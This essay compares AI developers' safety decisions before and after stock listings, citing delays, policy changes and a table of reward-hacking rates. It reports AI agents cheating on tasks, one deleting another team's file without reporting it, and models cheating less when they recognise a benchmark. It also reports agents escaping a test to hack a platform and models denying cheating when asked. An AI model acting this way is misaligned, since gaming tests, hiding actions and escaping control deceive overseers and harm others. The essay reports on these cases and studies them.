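Anthropic's six-week delay of a pretraining run may have given investors little to object to. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls this estimate slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the pretraining run waits. If the forecast is right, the company also kept most of its commercial progress, so the delay was a smaller sacrifice than its length suggests.

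The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept to it while AI was speeding up AI research. Lifland's group estimated that the wait would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model and found a delay of 37 days in reaching superintelligence. In both cases researchers lose little, because they can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these numbers are rough because they come from one forecasting model of a process that nobody has yet observed.

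Several safety researchers thought Anthropic had offered far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) judged that the company was now proposing to slow to 85, when it needed to stop. Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

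A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gave the company more credit, pointing out that moving researchers from capabilities to safety was also a sacrifice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the middle view that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

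### Decisions before any listing

Developers had weakened their safety practices while they were still private companies. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangers, down from months. People familiar with the tests blamed competition to release models first. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, but the testers who complained of too little time could judge this better than outsiders.

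That month OpenAI also changed its safety policy so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, directly admitting that a competitor's conduct can lower a developer's standards.

Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a commitment not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead.

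Both companies were raising large sums from private investors, who may have added to the pressure. But the reasons people gave at the time were about rivals. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, also says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. It does not mention shareholders, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole industry.

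Anthropic loosened its promise nine months before its listing and announced a costly delay just after it, the opposite order from the one in a simple version of the Boeing story. This doesn't mean that public shareholders made the company more careful. The delay was a single decision that Anthropic could cancel, whereas the old policy was a standing rule meant to hold even when following it was expensive.

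### Google and xAI

In March 2025 Google, whose parent company Alphabet has been listed since 2004, released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the safety documentation that developers usually publish with a new model. It published a short version about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a commitment it had made at an international AI summit. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it published full documentation when a model became generally available.

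Google probably published the safety document late because it was hurrying to catch up with OpenAI, not because it wanted to save money. Writing such a document costs very little compared with training a model. OpenAI was still private, so pressure from rivals is again a more obvious cause than pressure from shareholders. The delay is also weak evidence about the model's safety, since Google may have run the tests and been slow to publish the results.

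xAI behaved worse as a private company. It missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished safety policy, and it released Grok 4 that July without a safety report, which it published the following month. In January 2026 users were getting Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI then restricted the feature. Of all these cases, this is the one in which regulators most clearly changed what a developer did. They acted after the harm had happened, however, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

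Public shareholders cannot be blamed for any of that, because it all happened before SpaceX, xAI's parent, went public. Grok has done badly in published tests of cheating since the listing, but there are no matching results from before it, so nobody can tell whether Grok has become worse.

### Safety ratings

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded developers on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received C+, Google DeepMind C, and xAI and Meta D. Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company were publicly traded and the other three developers were private, so one developer of each kind received a D. The grades depend on what companies disclose and what the institute values.

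Tests of the models themselves are more direct. On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space but deleted a large file another team was still using, and did not report it. The results below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

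| Model | Company | Stock listing | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | None | 0.8 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | None | 1.1 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Since November 2026 | 4.1 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Since November 2026 | 4.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Alphabet | Since 2004 | 8.0 percent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Alphabet | Since 2004 | 18.6 percent |
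| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | Since June 2026 | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Alphabet | Since 2004 | 62.8 percent |

Anthropic released both Claude models before its listing, so it counts here as a private company. On that basis, the private developers did better than the listed ones. OpenAI also did better than Google in Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against misuse. An attacker seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 percent chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in a single attempt, and a 5.7 percent chance with Gemini 4 Neon.

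However, the largest gap in the table is between two companies only if we judge Google by its weakest model. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 55 percentage points apart, although they have the same owner, shareholders and chief executive. The best models from the four companies range from 0.8 to 50.9 percent, a slightly smaller spread. Something other than a stock listing must therefore have a large effect on cheating. Flash belongs to an older generation and to Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and either difference could matter.

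A low cheating rate on a test may also reflect the model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts at a task that tempts models to cheat, but in only 7 percent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative. If the result holds up, developers under pressure to score well could end up with models that behave well mainly when they expect to be checked.

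Good test scores don't guarantee a good record either. OpenAI's models did best in Gray Swan's test, yet in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem by the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra four months later. Also in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

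### Too few companies and too little time

The two developers that were private when they released their best models ranked first and second of the four on those models. This would happen by chance one time in six if being publicly traded made no difference. The four companies also differ in age, products, leadership and how much they depend on selling AI to businesses, and any of these could affect how their models behave.

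Comparing the companies before and after they listed is no more informative yet. When Gray Swan published its results, SpaceX had been listed for less than six months and Anthropic for less than two weeks. A company needs months to train and release a model, so most of what outsiders can measure today reflects decisions made before either listing. Boeing's critics can examine more than two decades of decisions since 1997 and still disagree about what caused them.

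Anthropic also delayed its model in easy conditions, with plenty of cash and revenue still growing fast. A delay while sales were falling and a rival had just released a better model would be much stronger evidence that the company puts safety ahead of its share price.
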